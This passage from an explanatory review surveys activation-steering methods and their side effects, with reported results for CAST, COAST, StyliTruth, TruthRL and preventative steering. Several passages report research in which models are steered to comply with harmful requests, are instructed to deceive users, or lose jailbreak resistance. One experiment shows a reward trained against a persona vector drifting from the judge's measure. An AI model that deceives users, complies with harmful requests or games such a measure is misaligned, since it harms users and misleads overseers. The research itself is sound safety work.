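where the angle brackets denote a dot product. Wv estimates what the push will look like when it reaches the later layer, and the dot product measures how far it points toward the affected behaviour. Fitting W and the probes took only 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers per model.

A small example shows how the forecast can produce opposite signs. Suppose the first number in an activation represents detail, the second represents hedging, and the layers in between double the hedging. The probe for thoroughness is (1, −1), because its score rises with detail and falls with hedging. The probe for disclosed uncertainty is (1, 1), because detailed answers also tend to contain caveats.

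| Steered behaviour | v | Wv | Forecast for the other behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = +1 |
| Disclosing uncertainty | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 1.6) | 0.6 × 1 + 1.6 × (−1) = −1 |

The cosine similarity of the two steering vectors is 0.6 in both rows.

Ong and colleagues tested the forecast on behaviours whose measured side effects they had held out. For the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, the forecast got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. The table also shows how well each method ranked the side effects of a new vector, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance.

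| Measure | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right sign, forecast | 68% | 78% | 71% |
| Right sign, cosine similarity | 66% | 75% | 67% |
| Ranking, forecast | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Ranking, cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Ranking, highest score that measurement noise allows | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The forecast ranks side effects better than cosine similarity does, but its advantage in predicting their signs is too small to distinguish from zero. Cosine similarity is symmetric, but it can still get most signs right because opposite-sign pairs are a minority. The forecast is more practical because it needs only a probe for the affected behaviour, while cosine similarity needs a working steering vector for it, which some behaviours lack.

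Predicting the size of side effects is harder. Some behaviours change easily whatever the operator steers, so a behaviour's average response to other vectors identified the largest effects better than the forecast did. But calculating that average requires a matrix of measured side effects for the same model. An operator who tested only the forecast's top tenth would find just 18% to 23% of the effects in the actual largest tenth.

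The results in the table cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could detect reliably. With all 67, the ranking scores fell to between 0.22 and 0.30. Most of the remaining error seems to come from the probes, because replacing Wv with the shift measured during steering hardly improved the forecast overall. The measurements also depend on the judge model. Its ratings closely matched those of a second judge model, but when one of the researchers rated 15 of the behaviours by hand, only four reached the level of agreement the researchers had set in advance.

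*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for directions taken from a learned dictionary, like those that Auto Steer uses. Simple statistics about a direction, collected without steering, helped predict how much else would change when steering with it. The evidence was strongest for GPT-2-small, Pythia-70M and Llama-3.1-8B and weaker for Gemma-2-2B. The most useful statistics differed between models.

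### Steering only on selected prompts

A vector can't cause side effects on prompts where the operator doesn't apply it. Conditional activation steering (CAST), which Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced, therefore uses two vectors. A condition vector c detects a type of prompt, and a behaviour vector v changes the answer:

h′ = h + αv if the prompt passes the test, and h′ = h otherwise.

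The vector c is the main direction of variation found by comparing activations on prompts of the chosen type with activations on other prompts. The test measures the cosine similarity between h and its projection onto c, which is the part of h that lies along c. With c = (0.6, 0.8), the activation (2, 1) has a similarity of 0.89 and (4, −3) has a similarity of 0, so a threshold of 0.5 would separate them. An automatic search determines the layer, the threshold, and whether to steer above or below it. For harmful prompts in Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model, the resulting rule was to steer when the similarity at layer 7 was below 0.048.

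Lee and colleagues used CAST to make models refuse harmful requests. Adding the refusal vector to every prompt made the models refuse harmless requests too, whereas CAST mostly avoided this:

| Model | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8 → 90.7 | 0.0 → 2.2 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 → 86.2 | 5.2 → 6.0 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 → 83.3 | 1.0 → 2.4 |

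The harmless requests were ordinary instructions, such as naming two countries that use the euro. Harmless requests that sound dangerous would be a harder test. CAST also works less well when categories are similar in meaning. When Lee and colleagues made a model refuse everything outside one category, the method worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions, which are more like other kinds of request.

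An operator can combine conditions, for example to refuse requests for either legal or medical advice. But rules that add refusal for some categories and remove it for others can weaken each other. The test for a condition can also respond to the wrong feature of a prompt, which may have happened when Siu and colleagues used conditional steering to reduce bias.

Conditional steering doesn't reduce side effects on the prompts that need steering. If a vector for disclosing uncertainty makes medical answers less thorough, applying it only to medical questions will protect the answers to other questions, but the medical answers will still be less thorough.

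### Steering only selected heads

A vector taken from the residual stream can include information unrelated to the target trait. Izawa and colleagues suggest that amplifying this information makes text incoherent, and that steering closer to where the trait first appears would do less damage.

To find that point, they compared persona vectors from successive layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the vectors changed direction sharply after the attention heads in layer 20 and then stayed stable. In Llama-3.1-8B, this happened at layer 14. They then calculated the dot product of each head's contribution with the layer's total attention output for the trait. In each model, the same three heads had high scores for all six traits they studied.

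Izawa and colleagues compared five places to steer a model, using the highest average trait score each could achieve while coherence stayed above 80 out of 100. Steering the three heads was best in 11 of 12 tests on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama. When they made Qwen more humorous, for example, the score was 60.7 from steering the three heads and 17.8 from steering the residual stream at the end of the layer.

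The exceptions involved making Llama more evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. For hallucination, steering the residual stream just after the attention heads scored 56.3, compared with 38.5 for steering the three heads. Steering the residual stream also sometimes did less damage to knowledge and instruction following when amplifying harmful traits. Steering heads may be harder in larger models, since Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B have such heads in several layers.

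These results mainly concern coherence. All six traits pass through the same three heads, so steering those heads to change one trait could still change others. Izawa and colleagues didn't measure whether this happens.

### Adapting the strength to each token

Steering every token equally also changes tokens that already show the wanted trait. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues reduced this problem for toxicity with a gate that sets the strength for each token. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, use a simpler rule to make models more honest or compassionate. A probe sets a boundary m along the steering direction, and their methods change only tokens whose position p is below it:

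- Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP) moves the token to a fixed target position s.
- Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP) moves it to p + 2α(m − p). At α = 1, this is its mirror image on the other side of the boundary.

The table compares these rules with adding 3 to every position, for a boundary of 3, a target of 5 and α = 1:

| Original position | Add 3 | StTP | StMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
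| 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 2.9 | 5.9 | 5 | 3.1 |
| 3.5 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Neither rule changes the last token. StMP barely moves a token just below the boundary, while StTP moves it all the way to the target.

Herbster and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B to deceive users or dismiss their feelings, then tried to restore the good trait by steering. On Llama, fixed-strength steering and the two new methods all restored much of the honesty and compassion while keeping the text coherent. However, fixed-strength steering lowered Llama's scores on all three tests of general ability and caused the most repetition in long conversations. StMP preserved general ability best and caused the least repetition.

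StTP mostly preserved ability too, except when it steered Llama toward honesty. In Llama, ordinary text often falls near or below the honesty boundary, so StTP changes many tokens that have nothing to do with lying. StMP makes smaller changes near the boundary, but it also improved honesty less. On MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure, StTP raised Llama's honesty score from 53.6% to 81.2%, while StMP raised it to 75.5%.

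The gains also carried over to Among Us, a social deduction game in which two impostors have to deceive the other players. When Herbster and colleagues steered the impostors toward honesty with StTP, the other players' win rate rose from 49% to 95%. An operator who wanted the model to play the game well would consider this a serious side effect.

### Choosing the least disruptive push

A push of a given size does more damage in some directions than in others, because a model relies on some directions more heavily. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, take this into account. They define collateral damage as the average squared change along directions other than the target. If h is the original activation and x the steered one, the damage is

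(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h).

The matrix Σ determines how much damage is assigned to moving in each direction. The COAST method estimates Σ from activations on ordinary text, so directions that the model uses often or strongly are assigned more damage. COAST fixes the length of the activation and its cosine similarity to the target direction, then searches for the x with the lowest damage.

Suppose h = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the target direction is (0, 0, 1), and the steered activation must have a similarity of 0.6 to the target. The simplest solution is to rotate h directly toward the target, which gives (0.48, 0.64, 0.6). If changes to the first number do nine times as much damage as changes to the second, COAST instead gives about (0.57, 0.56, 0.6). It changes the first number less and the second more, which lowers the total damage from changing these two numbers from 0.155 to 0.065. The third number changes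 by the same amount either way.

Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST by steering four models to comply with harmful requests while measuring their accuracy on six sets of 100 ordinary questions. At the same rate of compliance, COAST's accuracy was up to 20 percentage points higher than that of plain addition. But almost all of this benefit seems to come from keeping the activation's length fixed, because direct rotation did nearly as well. These are averages over a range of steering strengths:

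| Model | Harmful requests answered (%), rotation / COAST | Accuracy (%), rotation / COAST |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 51.7 / 52.1 | 66.0 / 65.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 52.7 / 54.8 | 60.1 / 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 7.6 / 6.9 | 71.4 / 71.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 19.3 / 19.5 | 71.9 / 72.2 |

COAST's extra calculation may add little, but it slows generation by only 0.9% to 4.0%. It can't make an ineffective vector work, as the low rates for Qwen show.

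On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the damage score had a correlation below −0.9 with accuracy on every test. This may only reflect steering strength, since stronger steering raises the score and lowers accuracy. A better test would check whether the score predicts accuracy among interventions of equal strength.

### Separating style from truth

An operator who already knows which behaviour will suffer can try to separate it from the target. In *StyliTruth*, Shen, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied how writing in the style of Shakespeare or *Dream of the Red Chamber*, a classic Chinese novel, affects the truthfulness of Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. When asked which birds can add numbers as well as humans, a model steered toward Shakespeare's style wrote that parrots, magpies and canaries have some skill at it.

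Shen and colleagues used probes to find the attention heads most sensitive to style and those most sensitive to truth. In heads sensitive to both, the directions for style and truth overlapped more than in other heads. Their method, StyliTruth, finds the main directions of stylistic difference in these shared heads and removes them from the differences between true and false answers. For example, if the style direction is (1, 0) and the truth direction is (0.6, 0.8), this leaves (0, 0.8) for truth. The method then steers toward both style and truth, adjusting the strength for each token based on how far its activation is from the average for the desired style or for truthful answers.

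The table shows the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative. DRESS is an earlier method for steering style.

| Method | Shakespeare (%) | *Dream of the Red Chamber* (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive activation addition (CAA) | 13.9 | 29.2 |
| Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) | 19.4 | 9.7 |
| DRESS | 33.3 | 30.6 |
| StyliTruth | 38.9 | 50.0 |

StyliTruth did best in both styles and had a slightly higher overall style score than DRESS. But the percentages fit a test of only 72 questions, so its lead over DRESS in Shakespeare's style comes to four answers. Unlike DRESS, StyliTruth steers toward truth as well as style, so a fairer comparison is with a version that steered toward both without separating them. That version scored 31.9% in the Chinese style. Separation seems to help, but it doesn't prevent all of the loss. With neither style nor truth steering, the score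 was 68.1%, 18 points higher than with StyliTruth.

Removing the overlap may also discard useful information about truth. Shen and colleagues argue that the loss is negligible because it roughly equals the number of style directions divided by the number of dimensions. But they use 64 style directions, and each head in this model produces only 128 numbers, so their formula gives a loss of about half in the shared heads. Separating the directions also doesn't guarantee that their effects will be independent, as Bhandari and colleagues found with personality vectors.

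### Training steering to protect another behaviour

Another approach is to train the intervention against a known side effect. *OPIUM* (2026) adjusts a steering vector so that it keeps its intended effect on one set of prompts but leaves the model close to its unsteered state on another. The second set might contain harmful requests that the model should still refuse.

In *STR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead change the part of the model that receives the vector. They replace one feed-forward network with a transcoder, a wider network that imitates the original using only a few active units at a time. They train the transcoder so that steering still works but doesn't change answers to harmful requests, and so that the model behaves as before when it isn't steered. An operator can then build steering vectors in the usual way.

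Yu and colleagues steered models toward corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction, and measured how often the models answered harmful requests from three datasets not used in training. With a steering vector trained only for corrigibility, the transcoder lowered this rate from 42.5% to 14.4% on Gemma-3-4B and from 35.0% to 12.9% on Gemma-3-12B. Corrigibility hardly changed on the smaller model and increased on the larger one. CAA vectors also made harmful answers less common on all three models tested, but their effect on corrigibility varied.

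This protection requires extra training, and the operator has to know in advance which behaviour is at risk. A transcoder trained to protect refusal may not protect against sycophancy.

### Testing a vector before use

These studies suggest the following procedure:

1. List the behaviours that must not change, and write prompts on which each could appear. Ong and colleagues used six sets of prompts for this reason, including ambiguous requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous.
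2. Build a control vector by shuffling the labels of the training examples, as Yang and colleagues do. Then rebuild the real vector from several subsets of the examples. If the control works as well, or the rebuilt vectors give very different results, collect better examples.
3. Use forecasts to decide what to test first, but not to rule anything out. If someone has published a matrix of side effects for the same model, check which behaviours change most easily.
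4. Try several strengths in both directions, and record the target and the side effects together. Choose the strength on one set of prompts and measure the final result on another.
5. Have the model write full answers, and check them for coherence, relevance and repetition. Test long conversations if users will have them. Add tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following, bias, truthfulness and harmful requests.
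6. Include cases where a crude vector is likely to fail, such as users who are right, irrelevant passages, jailbreaks and languages other than English.
7. Match the remedy to any side effect that remains. Conditional steering suits side effects on prompts that don't need steering, while selected heads or token-level strength may help with incoherent text. Training can protect a specific behaviour. Repeat the tests afterwards, because a remedy can have side effects of its own.

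## How does steering compare with prompting and training?

An operator can often change a trait with a prompt or further training instead of a steering vector, and so avoid the tests that a vector requires. In direct comparisons, a good prompt usually does better than a plain difference-of-means vector. Newer steering methods can match prompts, but they learn from a prompt that already works. Most of these comparisons measure how well a method adds a trait or topic, and fewer measure how well it suppresses one.

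### AxBench: working a concept into an answer

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested whether each method could make Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B work a given concept into answers to unrelated instructions. The 500 concepts were mostly topics, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and not character traits. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, relevance and fluency, and the overall score was the harmonic mean:

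score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency).

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A method therefore can't succeed by repeating the concept in nonsense. These are averages over two layers of each model:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another model | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
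| LoRA (training a small set of added weights) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained steering vector) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Prompting worked much better on the larger model, while difference-of-means steering didn't improve. Yet difference of means was among the best methods for detecting whether a text contained a concept.

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions from a model's activations without labelled examples. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that it scores low partly because its directions are badly labelled. When they chose directions using tagged Stack Exchange posts and tuned the strength of each one, the score rose close to LoRA's but stayed below prompting's. They also note that the comparison favours prompts, because developers train these models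 to follow instructions. That matters for judging steering as a science, but an operator who uses prompts still benefits from that training.

### Evil, sycophancy and hallucination

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, looked at why plain vectors fall behind. They measured how much a prompt for sycophancy shifts the activations of Llama-3.2-3B at each token, and found large shifts at some tokens and almost none at others. A fixed vector pushes every token equally. Their alternative calculates the strength from the activation itself:

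h′ = h + α · max(h·w + b, 0) · v.

If h·w + b is negative, the token's activation doesn't change. If it is 2, the activation moves by 2αv. Training adjusts w, b and v until the steered activations resemble the ones the prompt produces. A-PSR, the version that steers at every layer, was one of the most effective methods in the side-effect tests by Yang, Jiang and colleagues.

Heyman and Vandeputte steered three instruction-tuned models toward evil, sycophancy and hallucination. For a fair comparison, they set each method's strength so that its answers were as coherent as the prompted ones. The table gives the average trait score out of 100.

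| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Trained vector with token-specific strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| A-PSR | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Varying the steering strength from token to token helped when steering at one layer but made little difference when steering at all layers. Most of the improvement over a standard persona vector therefore came from training the vectors and steering at more layers.

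The comparison also depends on how much coherence is required. When Heyman and Vandeputte allowed coherence to fall to 80 out of 100, the plain vector's score on Qwen rose from 34.8 to 74.8. This may explain why Bas and Novak, who didn't hold coherence equal, found that steering matched prompting on some kinds of behaviour.

Whether prompting or steering worked better for precise formatting instructions depended on the model. Gemma-2-9B followed 85.7% of the instructions with prompting and 71.9% with the best steering method. Prompting was also slightly better on Phi-3-mini. Mistral-7B followed 69.2% with the best steering method and 61.8% with prompting, and the best steering method was also ahead by about 2 points on Gemma-2-2B. Combining a prompt with one of the steering methods raised Gemma-2-9B's figure to 93.1% with almost no loss of coherence. However, adding Inference-Time Intervention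 to a few-shot prompt had given LLaMA-7B only a small gain in truthfulness.

### Emotions and personality

Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, compared all three approaches on emotions. They measured how often free-text answers expressed the intended emotion, and whether the model picked that emotion when asked how it felt. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

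| Method | Intended emotion in text (%) | Intended emotion in self-report (%) | Coherence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 77.5 | 100 | 4.6 |
| Instruction with examples | 87.3 | 100 | 4.3 |
| Difference of means, two middle layers | 74.6 | 98.6 | 3.8 |
| Probe vector, all layers | 92.4 | 33.8 | 1.7 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 73.5 | 46.7 | 4.3 |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | 57.8 | 34.0 | 3.8 |

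Steering every layer produced the most emotional text but made it incoherent. Prompting gave the best results overall. Results were broadly similar for Llama-3.1-70B, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B.

Steering controlled intensity better than prompting did. Replacing "slightly" with "intensely" in a prompt changed the tone but often left the amount of emotion about the same, whereas raising the steering strength increased it steadily. For extraversion, steering with a vector in a few middle layers matched or beat the best prompt on two of three measures. Fine-tuned models did well on a multiple-choice personality questionnaire but worse on open-ended tests, so judging them by the questionnaire alone would have overestimated what they had learned.

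Prompts and training can have side effects too. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that making Llama-3.1-8B joyful weakened its resistance to jailbreaks, whether they used a steering vector or a prompt. Fine-tuning the model for neuroticism also weakened its resistance. Some side effects of steering may therefore come from the trait itself, and switching methods wouldn't remove them.

### Suppressing unwanted traits

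Results are mixed on how well steering suppresses unwanted traits compared with prompting and training. DPO reduced toxicity more than subtracting a vector did, and a neutral prompt removed most of the sycophancy in Buchan's test. However, Genadi and colleagues' head-level steering protected correct TruthfulQA answers better than a truthfulness prompt did.

When a prompt caused the behaviour, as in Buchan's test, another prompt is the obvious first thing to try. It may help less when the behaviour persists under neutral instructions. Suppression studies seldom tune a prompt, a vector and a fine-tuned model equally carefully on the same examples, so they don't support a general ranking of the three methods.

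### Training a model to admit ignorance

Training can address hallucination by changing the reward for guessing. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer.

If a model has a probability p of answering correctly, the expected reward for answering is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

Abstaining earns 0, so answering scores better on average only if p, the chance of being right, is above one half. A simpler reward gives −1 to both wrong answers and "I don't know", so guessing scores better on average than abstaining whenever there is any chance of being right.

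TruthRL trains with GRPO, which samples several answers to each question and compares their rewards. If one answer abstains and another is wrong, both get −1 under the simpler reward, so training favours neither. Under TruthRL's reward they get 0 and −1, so training favours abstaining. If one answer abstains and another is correct, TruthRL's reward gives them 0 and +1, so training favours answering. The model can thus learn to abstain on some questions and answer others.

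The main result comes from testing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a question-answering benchmark, with retrieved documents in the prompt. R-Tuning fine-tunes the model to say "I don't know" to questions it got wrong in all 256 attempts.

| Method | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 50.7 | 49.3 | 0.0 |
| R-Tuning | 48.4 | 33.1 | 18.5 |
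| Reinforcement learning, simpler reward | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| TruthRL | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |

TruthRL cut wrong answers, which Wei and colleagues count as hallucinations, from 43.5% to 19.4%, and gave more correct answers than prompting. Training with a simpler reward gave the most correct answers, but the model almost never declined to answer.

Without retrieved documents, the improvement came almost entirely from abstaining. Llama's wrong answers fell from 44.5% to 16.3%, while its correct answers fell slightly, from 40.1% to 38.7%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's wrong answers fell from 48.1% to 8.7%, but its correct answers fell more than Llama's, from 30.6% to 24.9%.

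This is a better trade-off than Nguyen, Xu and colleagues got by amplifying the components that favour abstention, which added about as many needless refusals as it removed wrong answers. But the two studies used different models and questions, and Wei and colleagues didn't test steering. TruthRL also needs training questions with known answers, while a steering vector needs only a few dozen contrasting examples.

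### Preventative steering

Steering can also be part of training. A model sometimes learns an unwanted trait along with a useful skill from its fine-tuning data. Chen and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors, proposed preventative steering, which adds the unwanted trait's vector to the activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards.

Adding an "evil" vector to a model's activations during fine-tuning can keep the model from becoming evil. Suppose that fitting the training examples requires an activation of 3 along this vector, and the model starts at 0. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they supply the missing 3. If the operator adds 3 throughout training, training doesn't push the weights in that direction, and the model returns to 0 when the operator removes the vector. If the operator adds 5, training pushes the weights toward −2 to compensate, so the finished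 model could show less of the trait than it did at the start.

In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this account in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They measured the training signal, which is the direction in which training pushes the activations. On evil examples, the signal normally pointed toward evil, but it pointed away when they added the vector. Preventative steering still gave some protection when they removed the part of the signal that pointed toward or away from evil, so the reversal can't be the whole explanation.

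They compared preventative steering with inoculation prompting, a method described in *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025). The training prompts include an instruction to show the unwanted trait, and that instruction is left out when people use the model. Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters, with an instruction that it always speaks Spanish. Without the instruction, the trained model answered in English but still used capitals.

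Grant and colleagues chose the strength of each method so that both interfered about equally with learning a harmless habit. These are the resulting evil scores out of 100:

| Training data | No protection | Preventative steering | Inoculation prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately evil | 34.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Intensely evil | 91.7 | 33.3 | 31.6 |

Protecting a model from learning a bad trait can also interfere with the skill an operator wants to teach. Without protection, the model learned a harmless habit, writing in capitals, 99% of the time. With preventative steering or inoculation prompts, it wrote in capitals only 51% to 55% of the time. Stronger settings blocked nearly all of the evil behavior but also stopped the model from learning to write in capitals.

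Preventative steering and prompting differed more when the model was already evil. When Grant and colleagues continued training such a model on intensely evil data, preventative steering left its evil score 61.0 points lower than unprotected training did, while prompts drawn from a set of three lowered it by only 0.7 points. A single fixed prompt worked better than varying the prompt, but still removed much less of an existing trait than the vector did. The vector's direction matters, because a random vector of the same length gave almost no protection.

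### Learning new facts and harmless data

Teaching a model new facts can also make it hallucinate more, perhaps because it learns to assert things it is unsure about. In a follow-up, the researchers who developed preventative steering fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts from after its original training. Its accuracy on them rose from about 6% to 93%, but it also became more prone to hallucinate.

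Steering the finished model away from hallucination restored the original hallucination score of about 20 out of 100, but accuracy on the new facts fell to 37%. Preventative steering, which is applied during training, reached the same hallucination score and kept accuracy at 79%. It also hardly affected MMLU scores, which steering during generation lowered substantially. An operator who can retrain the model would therefore lose much less by steering during training, but would still lose 14 points of accuracy on the new facts.

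The developers also tried preventative steering on ordinary medical data that doesn't teach bad traits. Evil stayed near zero, and sycophancy and hallucination fell from their usual low levels to almost nothing. MMLU scores barely changed, but MMLU wouldn't detect whether the model had become less willing to agree with users who are right or to answer questions it could answer correctly. One would expect both side effects from pushing sycophancy and hallucination so low.

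### Using a persona vector as a training reward

A persona vector can also measure a trait, by the position of an answer's activations along it. It is tempting to reward a model for lowering that number. In one small experiment, a Stanford student tried this with sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions on which the user endorsed a wrong answer. The reward was

correct − (judge's score / 100) − (position along the vector, in standard deviations).

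The first term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how much it deferred to the user. After training, the average position along the sycophancy vector was 2.76 lower, a drop of more than one standard deviation. But the judge's score fell by only 1.7 points, which could easily be chance, and accuracy hardly changed.

The difference in reward scales probably contributed. Moving one standard deviation along the vector gave the same reward as lowering the judge's score from 100 to 0, and the model could move further for more reward. About 73% of the shift came from changes in the text, which also measured as less sycophantic in the original model's activations. The rest came from changes in how the trained model processed the same text.

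The two measures still diverged when the reward left out the vector. In two runs that penalised only the judge's score, that score fell by 4.4 and 7.5 points, while the position along the vector rose by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The combined reward was tested in only one run, with one set of weights for its terms, so a different balance might have worked. Still, the result is a reason to keep a persona vector as an independent check instead of training against it.

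### What steering requires, and who uses it

Anyone can write a prompt, and the same prompt often works on several models, but steering requires access to the activations and separate tuning for each model. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, the steering strength chosen for the sceptical roles was 2,000 on Gemma 2 27B and 200 on Qwen 3 32B, because Qwen's activations are much smaller at the layer used.

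In return, steering gives the operator an intervention whose strength can be adjusted and which users can't remove by telling the model to ignore its instructions. Users may still be able to override it with other prompts. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* found that personality cues in a prompt overrode its steering vectors, and concludes that fine-tuning seems more reliable for changing behaviour broadly.

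AI companies use trait steering in research. OpenAI steered GPT-4o along its "toxic persona" direction to test what causes misaligned answers, Goodfire built the Auto Steer tool, and a fellowship programme at Anthropic supported the follow-up work on preventative steering. These examples don't show that any company steers the traits of an assistant it has released. Outsiders might not be able to tell if one did, because preventative steering leaves no vector to find in the finished model.
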